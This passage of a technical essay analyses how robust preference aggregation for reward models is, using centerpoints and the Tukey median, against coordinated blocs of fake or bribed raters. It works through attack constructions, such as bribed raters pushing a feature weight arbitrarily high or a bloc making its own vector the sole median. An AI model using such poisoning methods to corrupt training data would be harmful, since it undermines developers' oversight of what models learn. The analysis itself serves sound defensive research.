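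Comparing clusters with labels from a few trusted raters works less well for preferences. It would show which cluster resembles those raters, but a cluster that differs from them could still be sincere. Evidence about who the raters are, such as identity checks, is more useful for judging sincerity.

### When everyone gets the same policy

Many developers need one policy for all users. Park and colleagues include single-model methods because existing RLHF systems work this way, and training and maintaining several models costs more. Some choices also affect people other than the user, so whether a model should explain how to make a poison can't depend only on the preferences of the person asking. Even Halpern and colleagues keep the number of reward functions small, partly to avoid echo chambers.

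However, a single policy could follow one rater chosen at random instead of the middle of the raters. Feffer and colleagues point out that this is strategyproof and proportional on average, though economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect from pooled comparisons in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). Their policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other answer. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A. The lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, so the policy returns A 60% of the time and B 40%. This matches the raters' first choices, whereas the pooled fit puts B first. The match isn't always exact, because pairwise results don't fully determine how many raters rank each answer first.

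They also prove that a group making up a share w of the raters can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. For a 20% bloc this limit is 60%, which is weak protection, but it falls to 20% if everyone outside the bloc prefers some other answer to the bloc's favourite. Proportionality leaves the majority worse off. In a test with film rankings, viewers preferred the policy's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% under standard RLHF.

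Mixing answers this way suits questions of taste better than questions of safety. If a bloc of 20% of raters wants a harmful answer, mixing returns that answer to a fifth of users, which is a serious failure.

A veto gives minorities some protection without mixing answers. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues use one to choose a single statement for a whole group. In the version closest to exact proportionality, 20% of participants can veto a statement if they all prefer more than 80% of the possible statements to it. Such a bloc can therefore veto only the statements it likes least, and can't impose its favourite. But it could still do damage if good statements are rare. If only 10% of possible statements are accurate, the bloc can veto all of them by ranking them last.

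### Clustering before aggregating

A developer could also combine the two approaches by clustering the raters, fitting one vector to each cluster and then aggregating those vectors. This helps when each rater gives too few labels to fit an individual vector, since members of a cluster share data. It can also help against a bloc if its members are scattered among honest clusters and each cluster's estimate resists a minority of false raters.

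The scheme is most useful when the clusters come from facts that the bloc can't choose. Suppose ten regions each supply a tenth of the raters and have equal weight, and the developer verifies where each rater lives. A bloc with 6% of all raters could take over one region if all its members lived there, since they would make up 60% of that region's raters. The bloc would then control 10% of the total weight, more than its 6% share, but it couldn't take over a second region.

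If the developer forms clusters from the labels, a bloc can form its own cluster by labelling alike. With four honest clusters and equal weights, a bloc with 2% of the raters would control a fifth of the total weight. It could get more by splitting into several clusters with recognisably different labels. Weighting clusters by size removes this advantage but still gives the bloc influence in proportion to its numbers. Taking a centerpoint of the five cluster vectors guarantees protection against one false cluster only if there are at most three features.

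Weighting raters by demographic group has a similar weakness if raters report their own demographics. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes jury learning, which models every rater and lets a developer set the weight of each demographic group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) notes that one such method requires self-identified traits such as race, education and political affiliation. Members of a bloc could claim whichever traits carry the most weight.

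Personalisation avoids part of this problem by reducing what a bloc can gain. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) found that giving each device in federated learning a personal model could improve both fairness and robustness at once. If a rater's personal reward model affects only the answers that rater receives, false labels mostly harm the person who gave them. The bloc can still influence whatever all users share, including any features learned from everyone's labels.

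## How many coordinated raters a centerpoint tolerates as dimension grows

When a developer uses a centerpoint as a single reward for everyone, the honest-hull guarantee holds as long as the coordinated bloc makes up less than 1/(d+1) of the raters, where d is the number of features. Withstanding k attackers therefore takes at least (d+1)k + 1 raters, including the attackers.

| Features | Worst-case tolerance | Raters needed to withstand one attacker | Largest bloc tolerated among 1,000 raters |
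|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 4 | 333 |
| 9 | 10% | 11 | 99 |
| 99 | 1% | 101 | 9 |
| 4,095 | 0.024% | 4,097 | 0 |

The last row has 4,095 features, one fewer than LLaMA 7B. With that many features and 41,000 raters, a centerpoint can withstand ten attackers. Recruiting more raters increases the number of attackers it withstands but not their share, so if one account in a thousand is false and those accounts coordinate, they exceed the limit however many raters are recruited.

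Discarding suspicious raters and averaging the rest doesn't raise the limit either. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) shows that various estimators of this kind break down when the coordinated fraction of raters is 1/(d+1) or less. Convex peeling, for example, repeatedly removes the raters whose vectors lie on the outer surface of the cloud. A bloc can line up its vectors one behind another, far from everyone else, so that each round removes only one of them along with at least d honest raters.

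### Symmetric opinion and the deepest location

The limit of 1/(d+1) assumes the worst-case arrangement of honest raters. The aggregate can resist a larger coordinated bloc if honest opinion is halfspace-symmetric and the developer uses the Tukey median, the deepest point, rather than any centerpoint. Halfspace symmetry means that there is a point for which every closed halfspace containing it also contains at least half of the honest raters.

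Suppose 100 honest raters are symmetric in this sense and k fake accounts join them. The center still has at least 50 raters on every side. Any location outside the honest hull has a side with at most k raters, all of them fake. The Tukey median therefore stays in the honest hull until k reaches 50, which is a third of all raters.

If someone instead bribes k of the 100 raters, the center may lose k raters from one side, leaving only 50 − k there. A point outside the convex hull of the remaining honest raters can again have depth up to k, so the guarantee ends at k = 25. Neither calculation depends on the number of features.

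Zhu and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. For symmetric opinion, the breakdown point under additive corruption is 1/3 with two or more features. Under replacement, it is 1/4 with three or more features, but 1/3 with two, because every set of points in the plane has a location of depth 1/3.

The proof for replacement starts with raters at the corners of a square. Suppose the features are detail, caution and humour, and 25 honest raters sit at each of (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), so nobody cares about humour. The only Tukey median is (0, 0, 0), and any plane through it has at least 50 raters on each side, counting those on the plane.

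Now someone bribes the 25 raters at (1, 1, 0) to report (−0.5, −0.5, 1000). The four groups become the corners of a tetrahedron. Every location inside it has depth 1/4 and every location outside has depth zero, so the whole tetrahedron ties for greatest depth, including the bribed raters' corner. A developer who takes the center of gravity of the tied region gives humour a weight of 250. The bribed raters can make this weight as large as they like by reporting a larger number in place of 1000.

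The attack works because it removes the group that balanced the raters at (−1, −1, 0). If 25 fake accounts had joined at the same place and nobody had left, (0, 0, 0) would still have had at least 50 of the 125 raters on every side. With only 24 bribed raters, (0, 0, 0) would have kept at least 26 raters on every side.

The limit of 1/3 depends on symmetry, which is a strong assumption, but it needs little else. *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (Liu, Luo and Zuo, 2018) proves it without the usual condition that no more than d raters lie on any hyperplane. This is useful here because a bloc whose members all report the same vector would violate that condition.

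Zhu and colleagues also describe a method with a breakdown point of 1/2 under replacement. It finds the symmetric distribution that best matches the share of raters in every halfspace, and returns that distribution's center. But the developer must specify how quickly honest opinions become rarer away from the center, and rescaling the features can change the result. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a method that avoids the rescaling problem can also reach 1/2.

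None of these higher limits applies to every centerpoint. Suppose 900 honest raters are symmetric on nine features and 100 fake accounts all report the same extreme vector. Every halfspace containing that vector holds at least 100 of the 1,000 raters, which is enough to make the vector a centerpoint in nine dimensions. Every halfspace containing the Tukey median holds at least 450 raters, so the median stays in the convex hull of the honest raters. An algorithm that may return any centerpoint therefore guarantees only 10% tolerance, even when the honest raters are symmetric.

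A developer can also use the comparison with locations outside the honest hull as a check. If the deepest location among all the reported vectors has a depth of 30%, no bloc with less than 30% of the raters can have pushed it out of the honest hull, however the honest raters are arranged.

### Too few raters for the number of features

The greatest depth can be low even if the raters come from a symmetric population. For n raters and d features, Liu, Luo and Zuo (2018) prove in *Some results on the computing of Tukey's halfspace median* that if no hyperplane contains more than d raters, every point lies on a hyperplane with at most (n − d + 2)/2 raters on one side. The main idea is to draw a hyperplane through the point and d − 1 of the raters. Tilting it slightly can move all of those raters to the fuller side, which leaves at most half of the others on the emptier side. With 5,000 raters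 and 4,095 features, the greatest depth is at most 9.1% of the raters.

When there are no more raters than features, the Tukey median can lose all its protection against false raters. If the vectors of 1,000 raters with 4,096 features are affinely independent, they form the corners of a 999-dimensional simplex, and every point in it has a depth of 1/1,000. The centroid of these tied points is the mean of the raters' vectors, which a single false rater can move anywhere.

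Zhu and colleagues estimate that, leaving out constants, about (d+1)/ε² raters are enough for the result to behave as it would with unlimited data, where d is the number of features and ε is the bloc's share of the raters. For a 10% bloc, that is 1,000 raters with nine features, 10,000 with 99 and about 410,000 with 4,095.

### Opinion with a single peak

A deep location can exist even if honest opinion isn't symmetric. A population is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, which rules out separate peaks and very heavy tails. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions are log-concave. *A generalization of Grünbaum's inequality in RCD(0,N)-spaces* (Brunel, Ohta and Serres, 2024) states that the mean of a log-concave population has a depth of at least 1/e, or about 36.8%, whatever the number of features.

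The result does not depend on the number of features because each halfspace is defined by a single direction. Along any direction, the raters' weights again follow a log-concave distribution, so it is enough to prove the result for one feature. The extreme case for one feature is the exponential distribution. When its mean is 1, exactly 1/e of the raters have a weight above 1.

For a population spread evenly over a convex region, Grünbaum proved the slightly better bound (d/(d+1))^d, which is 44.4% with two features, 38.7% with nine and 37.0% with 99. *Data depth and floating body* (Nagy, Schütt and Werner, 2018) credits the economists Caplin and Nalebuff with extending the result to log-concave populations and to some with heavier tails. The guaranteed depth falls as the tails get heavier and approaches zero near the point where the population no longer has a mean.

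The bound of 1/e concerns the mean of the honest raters, which a developer can't calculate without knowing who is honest. Its use is to show that a deep location exists, so that the Tukey median of all the raters must be deep too. If the honest raters' greatest depth is Π, that location keeps a depth of at least (1 − ε)Π after a bloc joins, while no location outside the honest hull has a depth above ε. The bloc therefore fails as long as

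ε < Π/(1 + Π)

*The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median* (Chen and Tyler, 2002) proves this bound for continuous populations. The bound is 1/3 for symmetric opinion, where Π is 1/2, and 26.9% for log-concave opinion. Under replacement, the same comparison gives Π/2, or 18.4% for log-concave opinion.

*Half-space depth of log-concave probability measures* (2022) shows that even in these favourable log-concave populations, the average depth shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. If opinion on nine features follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in every direction, a typical rater is about 3 standard deviations from the center and has a depth of only 0.13%. A developer therefore can't use one typical rater's vector in place of the Tukey median.

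### Clustered disagreement

It is uncertain whether human preferences come close to these conditions. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* notes that voters' ideal points in real data typically form clusters. Clustered points are generally neither symmetric nor single-peaked. Raters' preferences may form clusters too, since raters also differ in what they value.

If the honest raters split into two equal camps, any point between them has depth 1/2, because every halfspace containing that point also contains at least one whole camp. Two camps therefore need not lower the tolerance, but it falls when there are several camps that differ in different ways.

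Suppose 900 honest raters form nine equal clusters. Each cluster shares one vector of nine features, and the nine vectors are the corners of an eight-dimensional simplex. A bloc of 100 raters can all report a vector that adds a tenth corner. Each corner then has 100 raters, and the bloc's vector ties for greatest depth. With 101 members, the bloc makes its vector the only Tukey median, the point of greatest depth. So the Tukey median tolerates no more than the 10% guaranteed for any centerpoint, even though honest raters outnumber the bloc by about nine to one.

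In an arrangement like this, the bloc only has to outnumber each honest cluster separately. With three clusters of 300 instead of nine of 100, the bloc would need more than 300 members, which is over a quarter of all raters. One large honest cluster would also raise the tolerance, so the number and sizes of the clusters can matter more than the number of features.

The conditions for a high tolerance are therefore close to agreement among the raters. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) show that requiring a 64% majority to change the status quo prevents cycles, in which each policy loses to another, if voters' attitudes are similar enough. They call this condition "social consensus". The 64% threshold fits the bound above because the largest share of the vote any rival can win against a location is one minus the location's depth, which is at most 63.2% at the mean of a log-concave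 population.

When raters broadly agree, the deepest point tolerates a large coordinated bloc, but the choice of aggregation rule also matters less. When opinion is fragmented, a developer has more reason to want a robust aggregate, but the tolerance can fall to 1/(d+1), which complicates the case for centerpoints. Real clusters are probably uneven and overlapping, so most groups of raters would fall between these extremes. The greatest depth in a real set of raters' vectors would show where that group falls, but nobody seems to have published it.

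### What a smaller bloc can still achieve

A bloc below the limit can still move the result within the honest hull. Suppose 80 honest raters and 20 attackers each report a weight on one feature, and every attacker reports a huge number. The median of all 100 weights lies between the 50th and 51st lowest, which both belong to honest raters. The attackers have moved it from the 50th percentile of the honest weights to the 62.5th, since 50 is 62.5% of 80. In general, a bloc that makes up a share ε of all raters can move the median to the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the honest weights.

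With two or more features, the Tukey median can move further than with one. Chen and Tyler calculate the largest possible shift when honest opinion varies equally in every direction. A bloc of 20% of raters can move the result to the 75th percentile of honest opinion in a direction of its choice. For a bloc that makes up a fraction ε of raters, the corresponding quantile is (1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε)). The next table adds the distance in standard deviations for a normal distribution.

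| Bloc's share of raters | Median, one feature | Tukey median, two or more features |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6th percentile (0.07) | 55.3rd percentile (0.13) |
| 10% | 55.6th percentile (0.14) | 61.1st percentile (0.28) |
| 20% | 62.5th percentile (0.32) | 75th percentile (0.67) |
| 30% | 71.4th percentile (0.57) | 92.9th percentile (1.47) |

These percentiles mean that a bloc of 20% of raters can reverse any single preference held by fewer than 75% of honest raters. If 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, the bloc can make the Tukey median rank B above A. In a majority vote on that pair, A would still win with 56% of the votes.

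A bloc does best by asking for something moderate. With 20% of the raters, it can choose any vector less than 0.67 standard deviations from the center and make it the exact result. Every halfspace containing that vector includes the whole bloc and more than a quarter of the honest raters, which is more than 40% of all raters. Every other point lies in some halfspace that excludes the bloc and contains at most half the honest raters, or 40% of all raters.

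If the bloc instead reports a vector ten standard deviations away, the deepest locations form a segment that starts at the center and is 0.67 long. The developer takes its midpoint, so the result moves by only 0.34. In the most effective attack, the bloc's vector is closer to the center than most honest raters' vectors, so a check for extreme vectors would miss it.

The largest shift in the table doesn't grow with the number of features, unlike that of the coordinate-wise median, but this depends on opinion varying equally in every direction. Chen and Tyler give a counterexample in which each honest weight independently follows a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric but has very heavy tails. A 20% bloc can move every weight at once almost to 1, its 75th percentile. With d features, the total distance is nearly √d, or about 3 for nine features and 64 for 4,095.

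For an arbitrary centerpoint, the guarantee is much weaker. If a location has a guaranteed depth β and the bloc has a share ε, the location's depth among the honest raters alone is at least

(β − ε)/(1 − ε)

For the median on one feature, the guaranteed depth β is 50%, so a coordinated bloc of 20% of raters leaves a depth of 37.5% among honest raters. The result could then be as far out as the 62.5th percentile of honest opinion. With nine features, β is 10%, and a 4% bloc leaves a depth of 6.25%, so the result could be as far out as the 93.75th percentile. It could be at the 90th percentile even without a bloc, so most of the possible error with nine features comes from the low guaranteed depth.

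### Vectors of limited length

A developer can prevent breakdown in the strict sense by scaling every rater's vector to length 1, which leaves each rater's ranking unchanged. Even the arithmetic mean then cannot break down, because its length never exceeds 1. But a coordinated bloc can still change the ranking that the mean produces.

For reward models, a more useful measure is the smallest bloc that can reverse a preference all honest raters share. Suppose 990 honest raters have vectors of length 1, each with a weight of 0.1 on accuracy. Now add fake accounts that report −1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. It takes 100 of them to make the arithmetic mean's weight on accuracy negative.

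With two features, every centerpoint keeps the weight on accuracy positive against up to 494 fake accounts, but with 99 features this is guaranteed only for up to nine. If the honest raters form 99 clusters of ten at the corners of a simplex, 11 fake accounts can make the vector they submit the only Tukey median, with a weight of −1 on accuracy. The simple mean of the scaled vectors withstands a bloc nine times as large.

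The mean tolerates fewer fake accounts when the honest raters' shared preference is weaker. If each honest rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten fake accounts can reverse the mean, while the centerpoint's guarantee doesn't change. When vectors have a fixed length, a centerpoint therefore has the clearest advantage over the mean when there are few features and the honest raters share weak preferences.

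## Whether raters can be placed accurately from their labels

A centerpoint's guarantees apply to the vectors a developer puts into the calculation, and a labelling project has only estimates of the raters' true vectors. If the estimates are far from the true vectors, a centerpoint can lie inside the hull of the estimates but outside the range of honest opinion.

### Fitting a vector to one rater's labels

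With fixed features, a rater's vector θ comes from logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For each comparison, let v be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The regression searches for the θ that makes the rater's labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, where θ·v is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

Each label depends on θ only through θ·v, so it gives no information about θ in directions at right angles to v. When Ana compared two answers in the earlier example, A had 2 more units of detail than B and 1 less of caution, so v is (2, −1). Her weights, (1, 0.5), give A a lead of 1.5. The weights (2, 2.5) and (0, −1.5) give the same lead, so Ana could repeat this comparison any number of times without revealing whether she likes caution. With d features, fewer than d comparisons leave at least one direction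 undetermined. Extra comparisons help to determine it only if the answers differ in that direction.

Once the comparisons cover every direction, the error shrinks slowly. Suppose each feature difference varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A label is most informative when the rater is nearly undecided, and m such labels give each weight a standard error of 2/√m. Squared errors add up over the d weights, so the typical distance between the estimated and true vectors is about

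2 × √(d/m)

The bounds for the pessimistic median contain the same square root. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and keeping the error the same with twice as many features takes twice as many. The formula underestimates the error for real raters, because labels on one-sided comparisons are less informative and its approximation is poor when m is small.

### Consistent raters and the length of a vector

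A rater who never contradicts themselves has no finite maximum-likelihood vector, because any vector that agrees with all their labels fits better when it is made longer. Suppose a vector gives the chosen answer a lead of 1 in each of 20 comparisons. The probability of all 20 labels is then 0.2%. Doubling the vector's length raises it to 8%, and multiplying the length by five raises it to 87%.

This would be common in practice. A classical counting result shows that with nine features and 19 comparisons, there is a 41% chance that some vector perfectly fits labels chosen by coin toss. The chance is higher for labels that follow real preferences. With nine comparisons or fewer, a perfect fit is certain.

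Researchers keep the length of a rater's vector finite in several ways. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, add a penalty on the squared length. Park and colleagues set a maximum length. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, give every vector a length of 1, since length doesn't affect how a rater ranks answers.

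For a centerpoint, this choice can decide which answers the aggregate prefers. Suppose four equal groups of raters have the weights (2, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2) on detail and caution. The segment from (2, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses the segment from (1, 2) to (1, −2) at (1, 0.33). This point is the only centerpoint, because every halfspace containing it includes at least two groups, and every other point lies in some halfspace that includes at most one.

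Now suppose the groups at (2, 1) and (−1, −1) label more consistently, so their vectors become three times as long, (6, 3) and (−3, −3). The only centerpoint is now (1, −0.33), so the aggregate penalises caution instead of rewarding it, although no rater ranks any pair of answers differently. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 would give a centerpoint of (0.45, 0.12) in both cases.

A penalty on length only partly fixes this problem, because its effect depends on how many labels a rater gives. Suppose two perfectly consistent raters agree about a single feature, and the penalty is half the squared weight. If the two answers in every comparison differ by 1 on that feature, the rater with five labels gets a weight of 1.2 and the rater with 100 labels gets 3.4.

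Applying the same linear change of coordinates to every rater, unlike rescaling raters individually, leaves each location's depth unchanged, but it changes the lengths of the vectors. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that learned features have no unique coordinates, because mixing them in any reversible way and adjusting the weights to match produces exactly the same rewards. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, yet it can change the centerpoint if a developer penalises length or scales each vector to length 1.

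### How many labels raters give

*PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets record which person gave each preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares two that do, PRISM and its own Community Alignment, with Anthropic's older helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table adds a set of judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, which *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used after removing people with fewer than 50 labels. The errors in the table come from the formula above.

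| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Rater identifiers | Typical error, 9 features | Typical error, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 115 | about 1,470 on average | not released | – | – |
| PRISM | 1,500 | median 19 | released | 1.4 | undetermined |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | released | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| Reddit summaries | 40 | about 4,000 on average | released | 0.09 | 0.18 |

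A rater whose true vector has length 1 picks the answer they rank higher about 67% of the time. With nine features, the typical error in placing a PRISM rater is larger than the length of that vector. *Drift* (2025) says that no PRISM rater contributes more than 50 instances, and that this is too few to build a gold-standard reward model for one person.

Ordinary users of a public service provide even less data each. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started with 33,000 conversations from 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, about 2.5 each. After filtering for data suitable for personalisation, 131 users remained.

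The Reddit data would let us place its raters accurately, but with 40 raters and nine features, a centerpoint is guaranteed to resist a bloc of at most three. Anthropic's data probably also has enough labels per person, if the raters' workloads were reasonably even, but without rater identifiers, nobody outside the company can use it to place them.

These counts also overstate how much can be learned from the labels, because the answers are often too similar. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models to respond to everyday prompts and checked which values the answers expressed. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that leaned towards traditional values. If the same were true of PRISM, at most about three of a typical rater's 19 comparisons would help to estimate the rater's weight on traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised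 the figure to 60%. In experiments where an LLM judge chose the preferred answers, models trained on the usual answers barely learned the intended values, while models trained on the more diverse ones beat the original model 70% to 90% of the time.

Choosing comparisons to suit each rater also helps. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair of answers whose outcome the current estimate predicts least reliably. With simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

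### What the errors do to the guarantee

If every honest rater's estimate is within r of their true vector, a centerpoint that lies in the hull of those estimates is within r of the true honest hull, because a weighted average of the estimates can't be further than r from the same weighted average of the true vectors. But when r is 1.4 and the true vectors have length 1, this bound is almost useless.

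The loss is greatest when all honest raters share a weak preference, which is the case where a centerpoint otherwise protects them best. Suppose every honest rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.1. With 67 labels each, the standard error on that weight is about 0.24, so about a third of honest raters get a negative estimate. The convex hull of their estimates then includes vectors that penalise accuracy, so a centerpoint inside the hull may penalise it too. Each rater would have to give about 3,600 labels to reduce the standard error to a third of the weight.

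The Tukey median is less fragile than this worst case suggests, because independent errors in opposite directions largely cancel. But they also spread the points out, which lets a bloc move the median further. For normally distributed estimates, the earlier limit of 0.28 standard deviations for a 10% bloc means the weight on accuracy could fall by 0.07 with 67 labels per rater, leaving it slightly positive. With 19 labels it could fall by 0.13, making it negative. If the developer knew the vectors exactly, this bloc couldn't change the weight at all.

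### A few features learned from everyone

The obvious remedy is to use fewer features. Recent personal reward models give each rater weights on a small set of learned features shared by all raters, called basis rewards. Bose and colleagues reduce 4,096 features to such a set.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On PRISM, with fewer than four training examples per rater, Bose and colleagues correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, where the pooled model scored 60.1%, the method from *LoRe* 60.0% and their own method 61.8%. The underlying models may explain part of the gap, since Bose and colleagues used fixed features from an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues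 trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled model with 7 billion parameters reached 64.0% on new PRISM raters, though on a different split of the data.

Four labels can't determine more than four weights, so any large gain on PRISM probably comes mostly from better shared features. These scores also don't measure how accurately the methods place raters, because even the true vector would predict only about 67% of choices for a rater whose vector has length 1.

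Some direct evidence suggests that a few labels from a real person are useful. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted weights to 15 comparisons from each of 28 volunteers, using basis rewards learned from simulated users. The volunteers then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that the estimates were good enough to help personalise answers, but not that they placed each volunteer precisely.

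Estimates of how many dimensions are enough range from about six to 32. With 40 labels per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six basis rewards, but their labels came from language models simulating PRISM users. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) lists defaults of eight for *LoRe* and sixteen for Shenfeld and colleagues' method. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. Their model wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own features. It needed at least 32 features to stay accurate when raters disagreed strongly, and about 30 labels to adapt well to a new person.

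Reducing the number of features from 32 to six would raise a centerpoint's worst-case tolerance from 3% of raters to 14%, but a small basis can hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues describe users struggling with a loss, some of whom want an answer that affirms their faith while others want a secular one. If no basis reward separates the two kinds of answer, these users may end up at the same point, and the aggregate can't protect either preference. Leaving out such a reward can also distort the weights on the others. If religious answers happen to be longer, for example, a religious rater will appear to value length.

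### A bloc's influence on the shared features

The centerpoint limits a bloc's influence only after the features are fixed. If the developer learned the features from all raters' labels, the bloc may already have influenced the space in which the honest raters' points lie.

Suppose a developer keeps only the directions in which raters differ most. Honest raters' weights on humour have a variance of 0.05. A bloc of 10% of the raters gives some other feature a weight of 1, and everyone else gives it a weight of 0. The variance on that feature is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it takes the last place in the basis and humour is dropped. Computing the centerpoint afterwards cannot restore humour. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues starts with a similar step, extracting the main patterns in the table of raters' labels, but then adjusts the features to fit the labels better.

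The proof of the honest-hull guarantee assumes that a bloc can't move the honest raters' points. This assumption can fail when a method uses information from other raters to place each person. Lee and colleagues place each person partly using patterns in the whole population, which helps when that person has given only a few labels. If a bloc helps to shape those patterns, it moves the honest points as well as its own.

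A developer can reduce this risk by learning the features from a smaller group of trusted raters, or by choosing a few named qualities by hand. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding agreed measures such as safety and factuality to the learned features. Bose and colleagues divide each rater's contribution to the training loss by that rater's number of labels. In the earlier example of five coordinated raters who supplied half the labels, this would reduce their weight in learning the features from a half to 5%. This weighting does not protect against a bloc with many accounts. The experiments in these papers also appear to assume honest raters.

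### General text embeddings

A developer could avoid learning features from raters by using a general text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But texts with similar meanings don't always appeal to the same raters. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe) gives the example of a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. An embedding model gave this statement a higher similarity score with a nearly identical sentence expressing the opposite view (0.87) than with a sentence expressing the same view in different words (0.82).

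The best of four widely used embedding models put the sentence with the same view closer in 48% of 875 such tests, and the other three did so in 27%, 8% and 6%. On real statements from online deliberations, the same four models predicted which of two statements a participant would rate higher 58% to 65% of the time. People who share a view often use similar wording, which probably accounts for most of that success.

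The embeddings do contain the relevant information. Blair and colleagues used participants' votes on each topic to learn a projection of one embedding down to 20 dimensions, which raised accuracy to 77.6%. Accuracy levelled off at about 20 dimensions. A preference vector can similarly give a large weight to a direction that has little effect on the overall distance between texts.

Raw embeddings still have far too many dimensions for a centerpoint to work well. A developer who kept only the directions in which texts vary most would probably keep topic and style and could lose stance. Finding the directions that capture stance requires votes, which a coordinated bloc could again influence. The projections were also specific to each topic, so a rater may need a different vector for abortion than for the minimum wage.

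The internal features of a pooled reward model may be no better. Barreto and colleagues kept such features fixed and fitted new weights for each simulated rater. The resulting models were no more accurate than the pooled model, which suggests that training without rater identifiers had lost the information that distinguishes raters.

### Two labels from each of many raters

Collecting a fixed number of labels from more raters makes each rater's vector harder to estimate. Yet Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound for personal reward models that is smallest when every label comes from a different rater. A centerpoint depends only on the distribution of the raters' vectors, so a developer who could learn that distribution wouldn't need to estimate any individual rater's vector.

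Ge and colleagues show that this is possible in principle. One comparison per rater is enough to find the average vector but can't reveal the whole distribution. For example, two opposite camps of equal size split 50–50 on every comparison, and so does a population whose vectors point evenly in all directions. A second comparison per rater can distinguish these two populations. If the two feature differences are 60° apart and both point towards the same camp, everyone in that camp picks the first answer both times, and everyone in the other camp picks the second both times. In the evenly spread population, a third of raters pick the first answer in one comparison and the second in the other.

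Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater determine the entire distribution of weight vectors if all the vectors have length 1 and the developer can find answers that differ in any chosen direction. The difficulty is the number of raters. The distribution can be described by averages of products of k weights, which give more detail as k rises. The bound for estimating these averages is of order d^(3k+2) raters, where d is the number of features. With nine features and k = 4, that is about 23 trillion.

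The bound may be very loose, but it suggests that small errors in the recorded shares can cause large errors in the estimated distribution. With 23 trillion raters, chance would change those shares by only about one part in five million. A bloc with 1% of the raters could change them by far more.

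## What correlation between raters does to the guarantee

A centerpoint of 1,000 raters has at least 1/(d+1) of them on every side, whether they formed their opinions independently or copied each other. The proof relies only on counting points, and the honest-hull guarantee follows from the same count, so it also holds for correlated raters. But correlation makes it harder to generalise from these raters to a wider population, and more likely that the number of mistaken raters exceeds the guarantee's limit.

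In an extreme case, a developer recruits one person and 999 others who copy that person's labels. All 1,000 vectors coincide at one point, so any half-space containing that point contains every rater, and its depth is 100%. In the population the developer wanted to learn about, the same point could have almost no depth, as a typical person's vector does when there are many features.

### Sample depth and population depth

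Sample depth is a location's Tukey depth among the sampled raters, and population depth is its depth among everyone the developer wants them to represent. The two are close if the sample is large enough and the raters are independent draws from the population.

Suppose half the population lies in some halfspace. Among 1,000 independent raters, the share in that halfspace will typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%. But depth is a minimum over all halfspaces, so the sample has to be accurate for all of them at once, and the error will be larger for some.

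The error stays under control because halfspaces can divide a set of points in only a limited number of ways. In the plane, a straight line can separate any subset of a triangle's three corners from the rest, but no set of four points allows this. In d dimensions the largest set that does has d+1 points, a number that statisticians call the VC dimension of halfspaces. Zhu and colleagues use it to show that, with high probability and leaving out a constant, the sample and population shares differ by at most about

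√((d+1)/n)

in every halfspace at once, where n is the number of independent raters. Sample depth and population depth can't differ by more than this either.

With nine features and 1,000 independent raters, the sampling term is 10 percentage points. A Tukey median with a sample depth of 45% then has a population depth of at least about 35%, but a centerpoint with only the guaranteed sample depth of 10% could have a population depth of zero. A developer needs more than (d+1)³ raters to bring the sampling term below the guaranteed depth of 1/(d+1), which is 1,000 raters for nine features and a million for 99. The bound is probably pessimistic for shallow locations, because the sample share varies by about 0.9 points in a halfspace that holds a tenth of the population, compared with 1.6 points in one that holds half.

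A developer needs this step only for claims about people outside the sample, such as the claim that at least some share of users would agree with each of the aggregate's preferences.

### The effective number of raters

Here, raters are correlated if they differ from the population average in the same way. For example, raters recruited in one city are correlated if they all value accuracy more than the population does, but not if they agree about accuracy only because everyone in the population values it.

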